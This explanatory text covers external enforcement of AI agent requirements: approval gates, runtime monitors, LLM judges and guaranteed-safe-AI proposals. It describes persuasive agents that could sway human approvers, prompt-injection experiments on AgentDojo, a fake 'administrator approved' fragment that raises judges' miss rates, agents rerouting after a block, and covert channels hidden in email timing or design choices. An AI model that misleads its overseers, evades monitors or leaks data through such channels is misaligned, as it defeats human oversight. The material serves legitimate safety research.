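Many companies would have a person check the agent's larger purchases. E then includes an assumption such as "the manager approves only purchases that the company needs". Bloem and colleagues advise scepticism about assumptions on any component whose role is filled by a human operator. Yet one of the methods they survey hands control to a human operator when the controller can no longer guarantee that it will meet its specification. That is reasonable for an autopilot, which does not try to influence the pilot's decisions. But a purchasing agent usually writes the request that the manager reads, so the manager's approval can depend on how the agent describes the purchase.

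Suppose a manager wrongly approves a fraction q of bad requests. The company could estimate q from past requests written by its staff. But once the agent writes the requests, q depends on what it writes, so a guarantee that assumes nothing about the model must use the highest q that any message could produce. Adding a second approver may also help less than expected, because both can fail for the same reason (a common-mode failure). If two managers each approve 10% of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, both approve only 1% of them. If the same misleading memo fools both, they could both approve as many as 10%, or even more if the memo makes each manager more likely to be wrong.

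A persuasive model can therefore weaken the assumption that an approver is independent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) has the best measurements of how persuasive models have become. It reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

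The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of these, 43 returned for a later experiment and received eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

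| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

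No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI systems' average. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI system increased the average donation by about 21 pence relative to the comparison group, and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

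The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

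None of this measures how often a manager would approve a bad purchase. The participants were survey-takers giving opinions on contested policies, with little at stake and no invoice to check, whereas a manager has a duty to the company and can refuse at little personal cost. Knowledge may help somewhat, since the AI systems' lead fell from 7.0 points among participants who knew less about an issue to 5.4 among those who knew more. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that misaligned systems might persuade the people auditing them, but did not test this. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted participants again five to ten months later. That decay matters for an election campaign but does little to protect an approver who decides within minutes.

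The models in these experiments were persuasive because the researchers had told them to be. An agent whose task is to get supplies bought has a similar reason to write a convincing request, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. So it would be unwise to assume that an approver's error rate stays the same when an agent starts writing the requests.

Some of the remedies constrain the environment. The company could limit how much the agent may write to an approver. The experiment with shorter, slower messages suggests that this would help only partly, because the restricted AI system was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater. The company could also hide the approver's identity so that the agent cannot tailor its case, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting results on personalisation. One study found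 that tailored messages were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects.

A stronger measure is to keep the agent's prose away from the manager. The manager could instead see a form that ordinary software fills in with the price from the supplier's catalogue and the current stock from the warehouse scanner. The assumption of independence then depends on the catalogue, the scanner and the absence of any other channel from the agent to the manager. Engineers can examine all three without studying the model. The agent would still decide which purchases to propose and how often. If a manager approves a bad request 5% of the time and judges each submission afresh, an agent that submits it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it through. The gate can block repeats by recording refusals, provided it can match a request to an earlier one when the agent changes the quantity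 or the supplier.

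## Which requirements a gate outside the model can enforce

The gate in the purchasing example could add up payments without error, but it could miss a refused request resubmitted in different words. Enforcement theory, a branch of computer security, studies more generally which requirements a component can enforce if it can only watch a system's actions and stop some of them. The theory assumes that every effect the system can have passes through the component (complete mediation) and that the system cannot tamper with the component.

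### Violations that show after finitely many steps

Alpern and Schneider (1987), in *Recognizing safety and liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence σ of states, and a property P as the set of runs that are acceptable. P is a safety property if every unacceptable run goes wrong at some definite step, after which nothing can repair it. Writing σ[..i] for the run up to step i, the condition is:

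if σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σ[..i]β ∉ P for every continuation β.

The beginning σ[..i] is a bad prefix. If a company allows transfers of at most $1,000 a day, transfers of $600 and $500 on the same day form a bad prefix, because nothing later can undo the breach.

This use of "safety" differs from the everyday one. "The assistant never sends email on a Sunday" is a safety property, even though a breach would harm nobody. Lives may depend on the rule "Somebody eventually answers every alarm", but it is not a safety property, because an alarm can still be answered however long it has been ringing. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, call a property like this, where every finite run still has some acceptable continuation, a liveness property. They also prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. The owner of the zoo with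 the turnstile wanted the safety property that entries never exceed payments and the liveness property that everybody who has paid eventually gets in.

### Monitors that halt the system

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studies mechanisms that watch a system run and halt it when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Such a monitor has three limits:

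- It sees one run, and knows nothing about what the system would have done in other circumstances.
- It cannot see the future, so it must stop a run that is unacceptable so far, even if a later step would have put things right.
- If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

Schneider shows that any policy a monitor can enforce within these limits is a safety property.

A gate cannot enforce rules about what information may leak, because of the first limit. Suppose an assistant must not reveal whether a client is insolvent. It could send an email proposing to meet at noon if the client is insolvent and at one o'clock otherwise. Either email is harmless on its own. The recipient learns something only because the assistant would have sent the other email had the facts been different, and a monitor that watches a single run cannot observe what the assistant would have sent.

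Some safety properties are also unenforceable. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the printer" is a safety property, since the 61st second completes a bad prefix, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. A gate on a medical device can enforce "no dose above 10 units" but not "a dose within the hour", because withholding actions never produces a dose.

Schneider's simplest example is a rule that a program must send no messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program opens a file, and from then on halts the program if it tries to send. A program may have many ways to read a file or send a message, some of them obscure, and the monitor can enforce the rule only for those that the engineers have identified.

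### Monitors that hold actions back

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) require a monitor to be sound (what it lets through always obeys the policy) and transparent (it leaves acceptable runs unchanged). The second requirement rules out a monitor that prevents violations by blocking everything. They prove that monitors that can only halt a program meet both requirements for exactly the safety properties, provided that a computer can check the policy and that doing nothing satisfies it.

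Ligatti and colleagues then consider a stronger monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress the program's actions and insert its own. This lets it simulate an action, hold it back, and release it once the whole sequence is acceptable, as a database holds back a transaction's changes until the transaction is complete. Edit automata can enforce what they call renewal properties, in which an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. These include every safety property and some liveness properties.

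"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is one of those liveness properties if a single confirmation can cover all the payments before it. The monitor holds the payments until a confirmation arrives and then releases them. This works if the confirmation comes from a manager, but not if it is the supplier's receipt, because a supplier cannot acknowledge money that the monitor is still holding. Ligatti and colleagues note similarly that a monitor cannot wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it.

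If each payment needs its own confirmation, holding payments back does not work even with a manager. Consider this sequence:

pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, confirm 3, …

If every payment is eventually confirmed, but at least one is always unconfirmed from the first payment onwards, a monitor that keeps actions in order can never release the actions it holds. Ligatti and colleagues prove this for a program that opens and closes several resources, which has the same structure.

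### An assistant that sends email and moves money

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to language-model agents. The work is a single-author preprint, still under review, and Ray credits most of the individual theorems to earlier research. What it adds is an account of how they fit together when actions are irreversible and some rules depend on meaning. Its running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three policies:

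- It never emails text containing personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- It never transfers more than a fixed amount c to any one recipient in a day.
- Once the user revokes its access, it sends nothing more.

After the gate blocks an action, the assistant continues. Shields, which override unsafe actions by learned controllers, work similarly. Ray proves that a gate of this kind can soundly and transparently enforce exactly the safety properties whose bad prefixes it can recognise with its memory and counters. The theorem assumes that the gate receives, without error, every fact mentioned in the policy.

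The proof has two directions. If the policy is a safety property that the gate can track, the gate blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix. A blocked action has no effect, so the run stays acceptable. If the policy is not a safety property, there is a forbidden run whose every finite prefix could also begin an acceptable run. Transparency therefore requires the gate to allow each step, and so the whole forbidden run. For example, under the policy "every payment is eventually confirmed", the gate has to allow a payment because a confirmation may follow, but if none does, the money has already gone.

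The gate can easily enforce the transfer cap by keeping a running total s for each recipient and day. When the assistant proposes a transfer of v, the gate blocks it if s + v exceeds the cap c, and otherwise allows it and adds v to s. If c is $1,000 and $600 has already been sent, the gate blocks a transfer of $500 but allows one of $400. For the rule on revoked access, the gate needs to store only a yes-or-no flag.

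Neither rule requires any assumption about the model's behaviour, so M is empty. E must still include a trustworthy clock, because an assistant that supplied its own dates could start a new total at any time. As with the separate accounts for each department, the total at risk grows with the number of recipients the assistant can pay.

A company that wants payments confirmed can choose a requirement the gate can enforce. "No payment before a manager confirms it" is one such safety property. Another is "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed", which limits the loss to a single payment. "Every payment is confirmed within three days" is also a safety property, but the gate cannot enforce this one, because it cannot make anyone confirm a payment.

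### Checking the rules before using them

A mistake in a policy can leave a rule that never blocks anything. Ray proves that no tool can detect such rules in every policy before the policy goes into use if the policy language allows two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero.

The reason is that a machine with two such counters can carry out any computation a computer can. Somebody could write a policy whose counters imitate a given program, one step per action, and which blocks when the program halts. A tool that could always determine whether a policy ever blocks could also determine whether any program ever halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The gate can still enforce such a policy action by action, but the people who write it can't rely on a tool to determine in advance whether it will ever block an action.

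The problem becomes solvable if counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and each recipient's records stay separate. Once a counter passes the largest number that any rule compares it with, its exact value no longer matters, so the tool has finitely many cases to search. Because the records are separate, the tool can examine one recipient in isolation. The search can still take a long time, but the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the policy. A daily cap fits these restrictions because each day starts a new counter instead of resetting the old one.

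Spending caps, rate limits, login checks and revocation also fit. The zoo's rule does not, because it compares two counters, coins and pushes. That rule is easy to understand on its own, but a language that allows such comparisons freely can simulate counters that go down, which makes the check impossible again.

### When a rule depends on meaning

To enforce the assistant's first policy, the gate must determine whether an email contains personal data. A counter cannot do this, so the gate needs a judge, a classifier that scores each email, and it blocks any email whose score reaches a threshold. The judge can miss a violation, or it can flag a harmless email and cause a false block. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

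As an illustration, suppose the assistant proposes 10,000 emails, of which 1 in 1,000 breaks the policy, and the judge misses 5% of violations and flags 2% of harmless emails. Then

missed violations = 10 × 0.05 = 0.5

false blocks = 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

The gate blocks about 209 emails, of which only 9.5 are real violations. An employee who reviews the blocked emails would release about 21 of every 22, and getting used to releasing them would make the real violations easier to miss.

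Adjusting the threshold cannot remove this trade-off. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, each rate of misses has a lowest possible rate of false blocks, given the information available. Ray points out that combining several judges or wrapping them in more software does not get below that limit if they all use the same information. Adding new information can make a lower rate possible.

Ray tested how much it matters whether a judge knows who gave an instruction, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. For each of 123 tasks, the judge scored the same action twice, once with the instruction coming from the user, who had authority to give it, and once with it coming from untrusted tool output. A judge that looked only at the action would do no better than chance, which is 50%. A judge with about 7 billion parameters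 gave the unauthorised version the higher score 97% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 56% for a judge with 3 billion parameters and 50% for one with half a billion. Knowing the source of the instruction was therefore enough to separate nearly all the pairs, but the smaller judges made little or no use of it.

In a larger comparison, 23 judges scored 97 user requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo. The chance that a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen user request ranged from 66% to 86%, and bigger models were not reliably better. The test was hard and partly unfair, because the judges saw only a line of instruction with no history, and some of the attackers' goals look harmless out of context. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, which included injected instructions and destructive actions, the 7-billion-parameter judge reached 98%.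 Llama Guard 3, a ready-made safety classifier, caught 85% of the violations in that set but only 54% of the attacks in AgentDojo, with about the same rate of false blocks. A company therefore has to test a judge on the kind of violation it faces.

### Blocking changes what the agent does next

Suppose two assistants behave identically until a gate blocks each from sending an email containing personal data. One then gives up, and the other tries to copy the data into a shared folder. Recordings made without a gate don't show this difference, so nobody can use them to work out how many actions the gate will have to block.

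Ray proves this with a two-step model. The judge gives every action the same score, so a gate that must let no violation through has to block every action that might be one. The first action is a violation with probability q. If the gate blocks it, the first assistant proposes nothing harmful afterwards, while the second proposes an action that is a violation with probability p. The expected number of harmless actions blocked is 1 − q for the first assistant and (1 − q) + (1 − p) for the second. If both probabilities are one half, the gate blocks twice as many harmless actions on average for the second assistant, although the two assistants are indistinguishable in the recordings.

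A gate that keeps a record of what it has blocked can also block fewer harmless actions at the same level of risk. In another small model, an action proposed after a block is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked action had a high score and 2% of the time if it had a low one, but the judge gives the new action the same score in both cases. With the risk of a violation held to 5%, the best gate with a memory blocks an average of 0.55 harmless actions per task. The best gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and the best with one fixed threshold blocks 1.14. These figures were calculated exactly, but the model is invented, so they show that memory can help but not how much it would help in practice.

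Ray also ran a small agent, with about 7 billion parameters, through AgentDojo's simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks while attackers' instructions sat in the material it read. Each of the three conditions covered 949 episodes:

| Gate | Proposed calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
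| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped nearly all the attacks, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. No attack succeeded in the 560 office episodes even without a gate, yet the stricter gate cut the share of tasks completed there from 26% to 16%. The lighter gate's effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. The two gates used different thresholds as well as different judges, so comparing them doesn't show whether smaller judges are better.

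To see whether blocking redirects an agent, Ray reran the 389 episodes in the three settings where attacks had sometimes worked, and compared outcomes task by task. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent and 5 only when it was present. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking led the agent into them, but this overstates the evidence because results also varied between runs of the same setup. Across two runs, these episodes produced 45 and then 38 successful attacks without a gate, and 4 and then 9 with the stricter gate. Some or all of the 5 attacks that succeeded only with the stricter gate could therefore be due to chance, though the argument about the two assistants does not depend on them.

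### Calibrating a judge, and what undoes it

A company can choose the threshold by testing the judge on known violations. The method Ray uses, conformal risk control, gives a guarantee without any assumption about how the scores are distributed. Take n known violations, a task of H actions, and a target δ for the chance that at least one violation gets through. The threshold is the k-th lowest score among the known violations, where

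k = (n + 1) × δ / H, rounded down.

With 99 known violations, a target of 5% and a single action, k is 5. Four of the known violations score below the threshold, and a new violation of the same kind has at most a 5% chance of scoring below it.

If k is 0, the gate has to block everything. For a task of 20 actions and a target of 5%, k is 0 unless the company has at least 399 known violations to test on. Ray's experiment with 23 judges had so few examples that a 5% target made every gate block everything. At a 10% target, a gate using Google's Gemma-2-9B as its judge missed about 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless requests.

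The guarantee also requires that violations in use resemble the ones in the test, as if somebody had drawn both from the same pile. An attacker has every reason to make them different. Ray added one sentence fragment of 16 tokens (word pieces), claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, to the text of all 35 AgentDojo attacks. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, misses rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. For the other three the change was within the range of chance. Some of the results were:

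| Judge | Misses before | Misses with the added claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 11% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 77% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 29% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (change within chance) | 26% | 14% |

In the 10,000-email example, a miss rate of 80% would let through an average of 8 of the 10 violations, up from 0.5. A model that found a wording the judge always misread could get all 10 through, and could then send more. The estimate of 200 false blocks would hardly change, so the company's records might look normal.

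Under Ray's bound, if rewording can raise the chance of a miss by at most η per action, the chance that a violation gets through during the task is at most δ + Hη. A company that knew η was smaller than δ/H could set a stricter threshold to compensate. But testing particular rewordings gives only a lower limit on η, and Ray lists as an open problem how to establish an upper limit for rewordings that preserve meaning. If rewording raises a judge's miss rate by 20 percentage points, this approach already cannot meet a 10% target.

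Even this bound assumes that an attacker changes only the text the judge reads, not the proposed action. A model acting against its instructions could also change the action, for example by spreading a customer's details over five emails or describing the customer without giving a name. To keep the original guarantee, the company would have to assume that the model's violations are no harder to recognise than those in the test set. That is an assumption about the model's behaviour, so it belongs in M, and the residual obligation is no longer empty.

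### Replacing a question of meaning with a countable one

The false claim of approval has no effect on the other two policies. A $500 transfer is still for $500, whatever the assistant writes beside it. Rules about countable facts, such as amounts, recipients and the order of events, can therefore be enforced entirely outside the model, as long as the model cannot falsify those facts. A rule about meaning needs a judge, and anyone arguing that the system is safe must then show that the judge is reliable on any action the model might propose.

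Engineers can sometimes avoid the need for a judge by adopting a stricter rule. As Schneider observes, a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the looser one, though it may also stop acceptable runs. "Never email anyone who is not on the approved list" implies the assistant's first policy without mentioning personal data. So does "send nothing to outsiders after opening a customer's file", provided that customers' files are the assistant's only source of personal data. This second rule closely resembles Schneider's example of the program that reads a file. It would also have prevented the coded message about the insolvent client, which no judge could have detected from the text.

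How much useful work the stricter rule would block depends on the assistant's job. An assistant that reconciles customer accounts seldom needs to write to outsiders, so the rule would block little. An assistant that handles complaints has to open a customer's file and then write about its contents to people outside the company, such as couriers and insurers. It could not do its job under the stricter rule, so the company would still need a judge.

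## Guarantees about outcomes that rest on a world model

A gate can count payments without predicting their effects, but many requirements concern the effects of an action. For example, whether a car will hit somebody if it speeds up depends on the road surface, the brakes and the people nearby, so a gate can enforce "no collisions" only by predicting the result of each action. In Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for guaranteed safe AI, a world model supplies those predictions. They think some AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as aircraft and nuclear plants, and they want developers of such systems to meet standards at least as strict.

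### What makes a system "guaranteed safe"

The guarantee comes from a safety specification, a verifier and a world model, and their definition sets a criterion for each:

- The specification encodes how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier shows, by a proof, a bound on a probability or something comparable, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.
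- The world model covers every future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximates those effects.

An over-approximate world model allows for everything that can really happen and for some things that can't. For example, it might assume that braking slows a car by at least 5 metres per second every second when the brakes actually manage 7. This kind of inaccuracy can make the verifier reject a safe action, but never accept an unsafe one.

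The paper's appendix gives a more formal version with four parts:

- A policy π takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns probabilities for its next action.
- A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that a car goes a year without a collision.
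- A verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the result must lie in a permissible range.

The world model returns a set of distributions because people cannot assign a probability to every uncertain event. A car maker may have good figures for how often brakes fail, but not for what a particular pedestrian will do next. The model can instead include every behaviour considered possible for the pedestrian, and the verifier must check the specification against each.

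In the notation used for the purchasing agent, the world model is part of E and the specification is R. Dalrymple and colleagues do not mind how developers built the AI system or whether anyone can interpret it, as long as the verifier can establish that the system or its output meets the specification. M can therefore be empty. But E must now contain a theory of every relevant effect the system's actions might have, and the verifier cannot check whether that theory is complete.

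### A car that can always stop

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. Each sketch has a specification, a world model and an AI system, but none includes a certificate, which is checkable evidence that the system meets its specification.

The most detailed sketch is of a self-driving car. Its specification is a ranked set of rules, with a smaller core that must hold even in situations the car's designers did not plan for. The world model is a collection of scenarios, with models of the car's parts, other road users, the road layout and the weather. Neural networks handle perception, prediction and planning. While the car drives, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they do not.

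A much simpler car, invented here as an illustration, shows what the remaining step could look like. The requirement is that the car never hits a stationary obstacle. Let v be its speed and d the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. The world model assumes that braking slows the car by at least a metres per second every second, so the car can stop within v²/(2a) metres. Define

B(v, d) = v²/(2a) − d

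If B is zero or less, the car can stop in time. Ten times a second, a gate looks at the speed change that the neural network proposes. It allows the change only if B would still be zero or less at the next check, and otherwise it brakes. The proof has three steps:

- B is zero or less when the car sets off.
- Neither an allowed change nor braking can push B above zero.
- In a collision, d is zero while v is positive, which would make B positive.

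The car therefore cannot hit a stationary obstacle, whatever the network proposes. Engineers call B a barrier function. Checking this one takes a few lines of algebra, but finding one for a real car is much harder.

If a is 5 and the road is clear for 25 metres, the gate allows speeds up to √250, or about 15.8 metres per second (57 km/h). On ice, where a might be only 1, a car at that speed needs 125 metres to stop. The proof is still valid, but one of its premises is false. The network can cause this itself, because it chooses the route and may take the car onto an icy road. To keep M empty, the engineers must either have the gate exclude icy roads or assume that a is 1 everywhere. The second option would limit the car to about 25 km/h with 25 metres of clear road, even when the road is dry.

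Pedestrians are harder to over-approximate than ice. If the world model allows a person to step out directly in front of the car at any moment, d can fall to zero without warning, and the only speed the gate can allow is zero. Any useful guarantee therefore has to assume that people will not do some things they could do. The system itself can make those assumptions out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, so that a failure rate measured over a million test miles no longer applies.

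### Better and worse world models and specifications

The paper ranks the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The two scales in this table are separate, so a level 3 world model does not have to go with a level 3 specification.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None |
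| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Natural-language rules that an opaque AI system interprets |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Logical formulas in which neural networks supply the meaning of some terms |
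| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context |

The top level of the scale for world models again has no world model, because the requirement must hold in every possible world. Such a requirement can hardly be about outcomes, since outcomes differ from world to world. "The gate passes at most 20 payments a day" comes close to qualifying, but "the car never hits anybody" does not. The strongest kind of assurance therefore covers little beyond the interface.

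Several specification levels include a judge. At level 2, the whole specification depends on one, as when a gate uses a language model to check whether an email contains personal data. At level 4, the judge is a term inside a logical formula. A proof about that formula is only as reliable as the neural network that classifies what counts as, say, "injured", so wording that makes the network misclassify a case also defeats the guarantee.

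The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need at least level 8. A level 8 verifier can quantify how much of the space of possible situations it has covered after a limited time. At level 9, the true probability of failure according to the world model cannot exceed the probability the verifier outputs.

The paper's appendix also proposes a definition of harm. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level of wellbeing, and a different action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose wellbeing runs from 0 to 1 and the default is 0.7. If a doctor prescribes a drug that leaves a patient at 0.5, when another drug would have left her at 0.8, the doctor has harmed her. If the default is 0.4, the same prescription does not count as harm. The definition is precise, but somebody still has to choose the default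 and measure wellbeing. The paper presents the definition only as a starting point.

Engineers could use a measurable stand-in for harm, such as the number of hospital admissions. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A more capable system therefore needs a more accurate specification. The same rough measure might be good enough for a weak planner but fail with a strong one.

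They also argue that a requirement on the whole system may be easier to write than a requirement on its learned parts, which favours placing requirements on the environment. Nobody can write down in general what it means for a neural network to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but engineers can say precisely what it means for the car to keep its distance.

### Would a short list of prohibitions be enough?

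David Dalrymple had put forward a bolder idea in December 2022, writing as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He called it the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, after deontic logic, the logic of what is permitted and required. It concerns existential safety, meaning that humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses control of its future. Let τ be a possible course of events over a limited period, and let f₁ to fₙ be features of τ that people can understand. Each feature is a number that is never above zero and falls further below zero the worse the violation. The hypothesis makes two claims about some such list:

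- If f₁(τ) to fₙ(τ) are all close to zero, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable.
- With technology that science can reach, it is feasible to bring all of them to zero with high probability.

The two claims pull against each other. Adding prohibitions makes the first easier to satisfy and the second harder.

*Safety First*, a collection of Dalrymple's statements on the subject, includes his comparison with hearing. A person who understands nothing about music can still be confident that it will not damage her ears if the volume stays below 80 decibels. The comparison is helpful but too favorable to the hypothesis, because people already know how loud sounds injure the ear, and one number captures most of the danger. Nobody has a comparable account of all the ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe.

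The features Dalrymple had in mind concern boundaries, which are called Markov blankets in mathematics. A person, for instance, has a boundary through which everything outside affects what is inside, and the AI system should not cross it. He thought this rule could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics, but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary and treating it would require the system to cross that boundary. An exception for patients who consent would make the rule more useful, but the system would then need to recognise consent, and a persuasive system can influence whether people give it.

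Dalrymple's plan also depended on three other hypotheses: that people could build and understand a sufficiently accurate world model, that algorithms could verify policies against it soon enough, and that time limits could stop a system from locking the world into one path. He expected that if any of the four hypotheses were false, developers would discover this before deployment. That is plausible for verification, since a verifier that cannot find a proof issues no certificate. It is less plausible for deontic sufficiency, because if the list of features omits a danger, the verifier can still certify a policy that causes it, and nothing in the process would reveal the omission. A commenter on *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubted that any finite set of rules would be enough.

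### Machines that demand a proof before they act

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building the checking into physical equipment. Software would carry a mathematical proof that it meets a specification, and hardware would not run any program without one. Devices such as drones and DNA synthesisers would be governed by what the paper calls provable contracts, with secure hardware checking each action against formal rules before the device carries it out.

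They apply this to the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. Under their scheme, the design program would not produce the virus without a proof that it was safe for humans, the synthesiser would not make the DNA, and the drones would not fly. The attackers would have to defeat all of these checks.

The scheme relies on proofs being easy to check, even though they can be very hard to find. A program of about 300 lines can check any proof in Metamath, a system for writing mathematics in machine-readable form. An untrusted AI system may therefore write both a program and its proof, as long as it does not write the checker.

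Much of this constrains the environment, but Tegmark and Omohundro also place a requirement on the AI itself. They expect that powerful deployed systems will not be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify. Instead, other AI tools would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof attached. This requirement is at least as strict as asking developers to align the model, and Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that some of the components it needs do not exist yet.

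The paper's subtitle calls the approach "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property cannot be proved, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful system may find.

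This is right for a computer with a finite number of states and a complete description, but for the physical world the theorem supports a weaker conclusion. If there is no proof, some world consistent with the axioms violates the property, but that world need not be ours. For example, nobody can prove that a car will stop without an assumption about its brakes, but the brakes may still work. A proof also doesn't rule out an attack on its axioms. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would answer this with hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, and they list a formal theory of tamper detection among the open problems.

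Some of these specifications are much easier to write than others. "Nobody can log in to this computer without valid credentials" needs no model of society or biology. Prohibiting a synthesiser from making any pathogen on a fixed list needs little more than the list. Prohibiting it from making anything unsafe for humans, however, needs a model of how any molecule might affect the body.

### Is a good specification as hard to write as human values?

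Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that a specification can be both safe and useful without first solving the problem it was meant to avoid. The hardest case they raise is conversation. A good teacher, a good book and a manipulator can all radically change a person's beliefs, and a rule about boundaries does not distinguish between them because they all act through what the person sees and hears. To allow teaching and forbid manipulation, the specification would have to define which influences are good for people, which is a large part of stating what humans value.

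Requiring a system to satisfy many candidate specifications at once does not obviously help developers who are unsure which one is right. The system might have no permitted actions, or it might keep the world on whatever path looks least harmful under all the candidates, even if nobody would want to live in the resulting world.

Supporters concede much of this, and accept that a general-purpose chatbot with dangerous capabilities would probably have to share human values before it was safe to talk to. But they argue that the public can benefit from such a system without direct access to it. Developers can deploy it for narrow tasks, each with its own specification. One example is a fleet of robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly damaging buildings, and that speak to people only from a fixed script. Supporters think the most likely failure is a system that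 does nothing, which they consider harmless.

This answer limits the approach to tasks for which people can describe unacceptable effects. The guarantee could leave M empty for the solar robots, but the chatbot's safety would again be a requirement on the model.

Narrow tasks also leave some room for influence. Suppose a system proposes engineering designs and the specification accepts 1,024 slightly different versions of each. By choosing among them, the system can convey log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits per design. Over 100 designs, it can convey 1,000 bits, enough for a message of about 125 characters to anyone who knows how to decode it.

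One remedy is to demand a proof that the proposed design is the only acceptable one. The system can then convey at most one bit per task, by answering or declining to answer. Few engineering problems have a single solution, so the specification would have to rank the candidates, for example by cost, with ties broken by some fixed order. But proving that a bridge is the cheapest safe one is much harder than proving that it is safe. Supporters would also accept a limit on the number of bits, which would reduce how much the system can convey but not prevent it from conveying anything.

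### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

A second objection is that the real world is too complicated to support a proof. Critics have argued, for instance, that nobody should expect a provably safe DNA synthesiser, because predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body, molecule by molecule.

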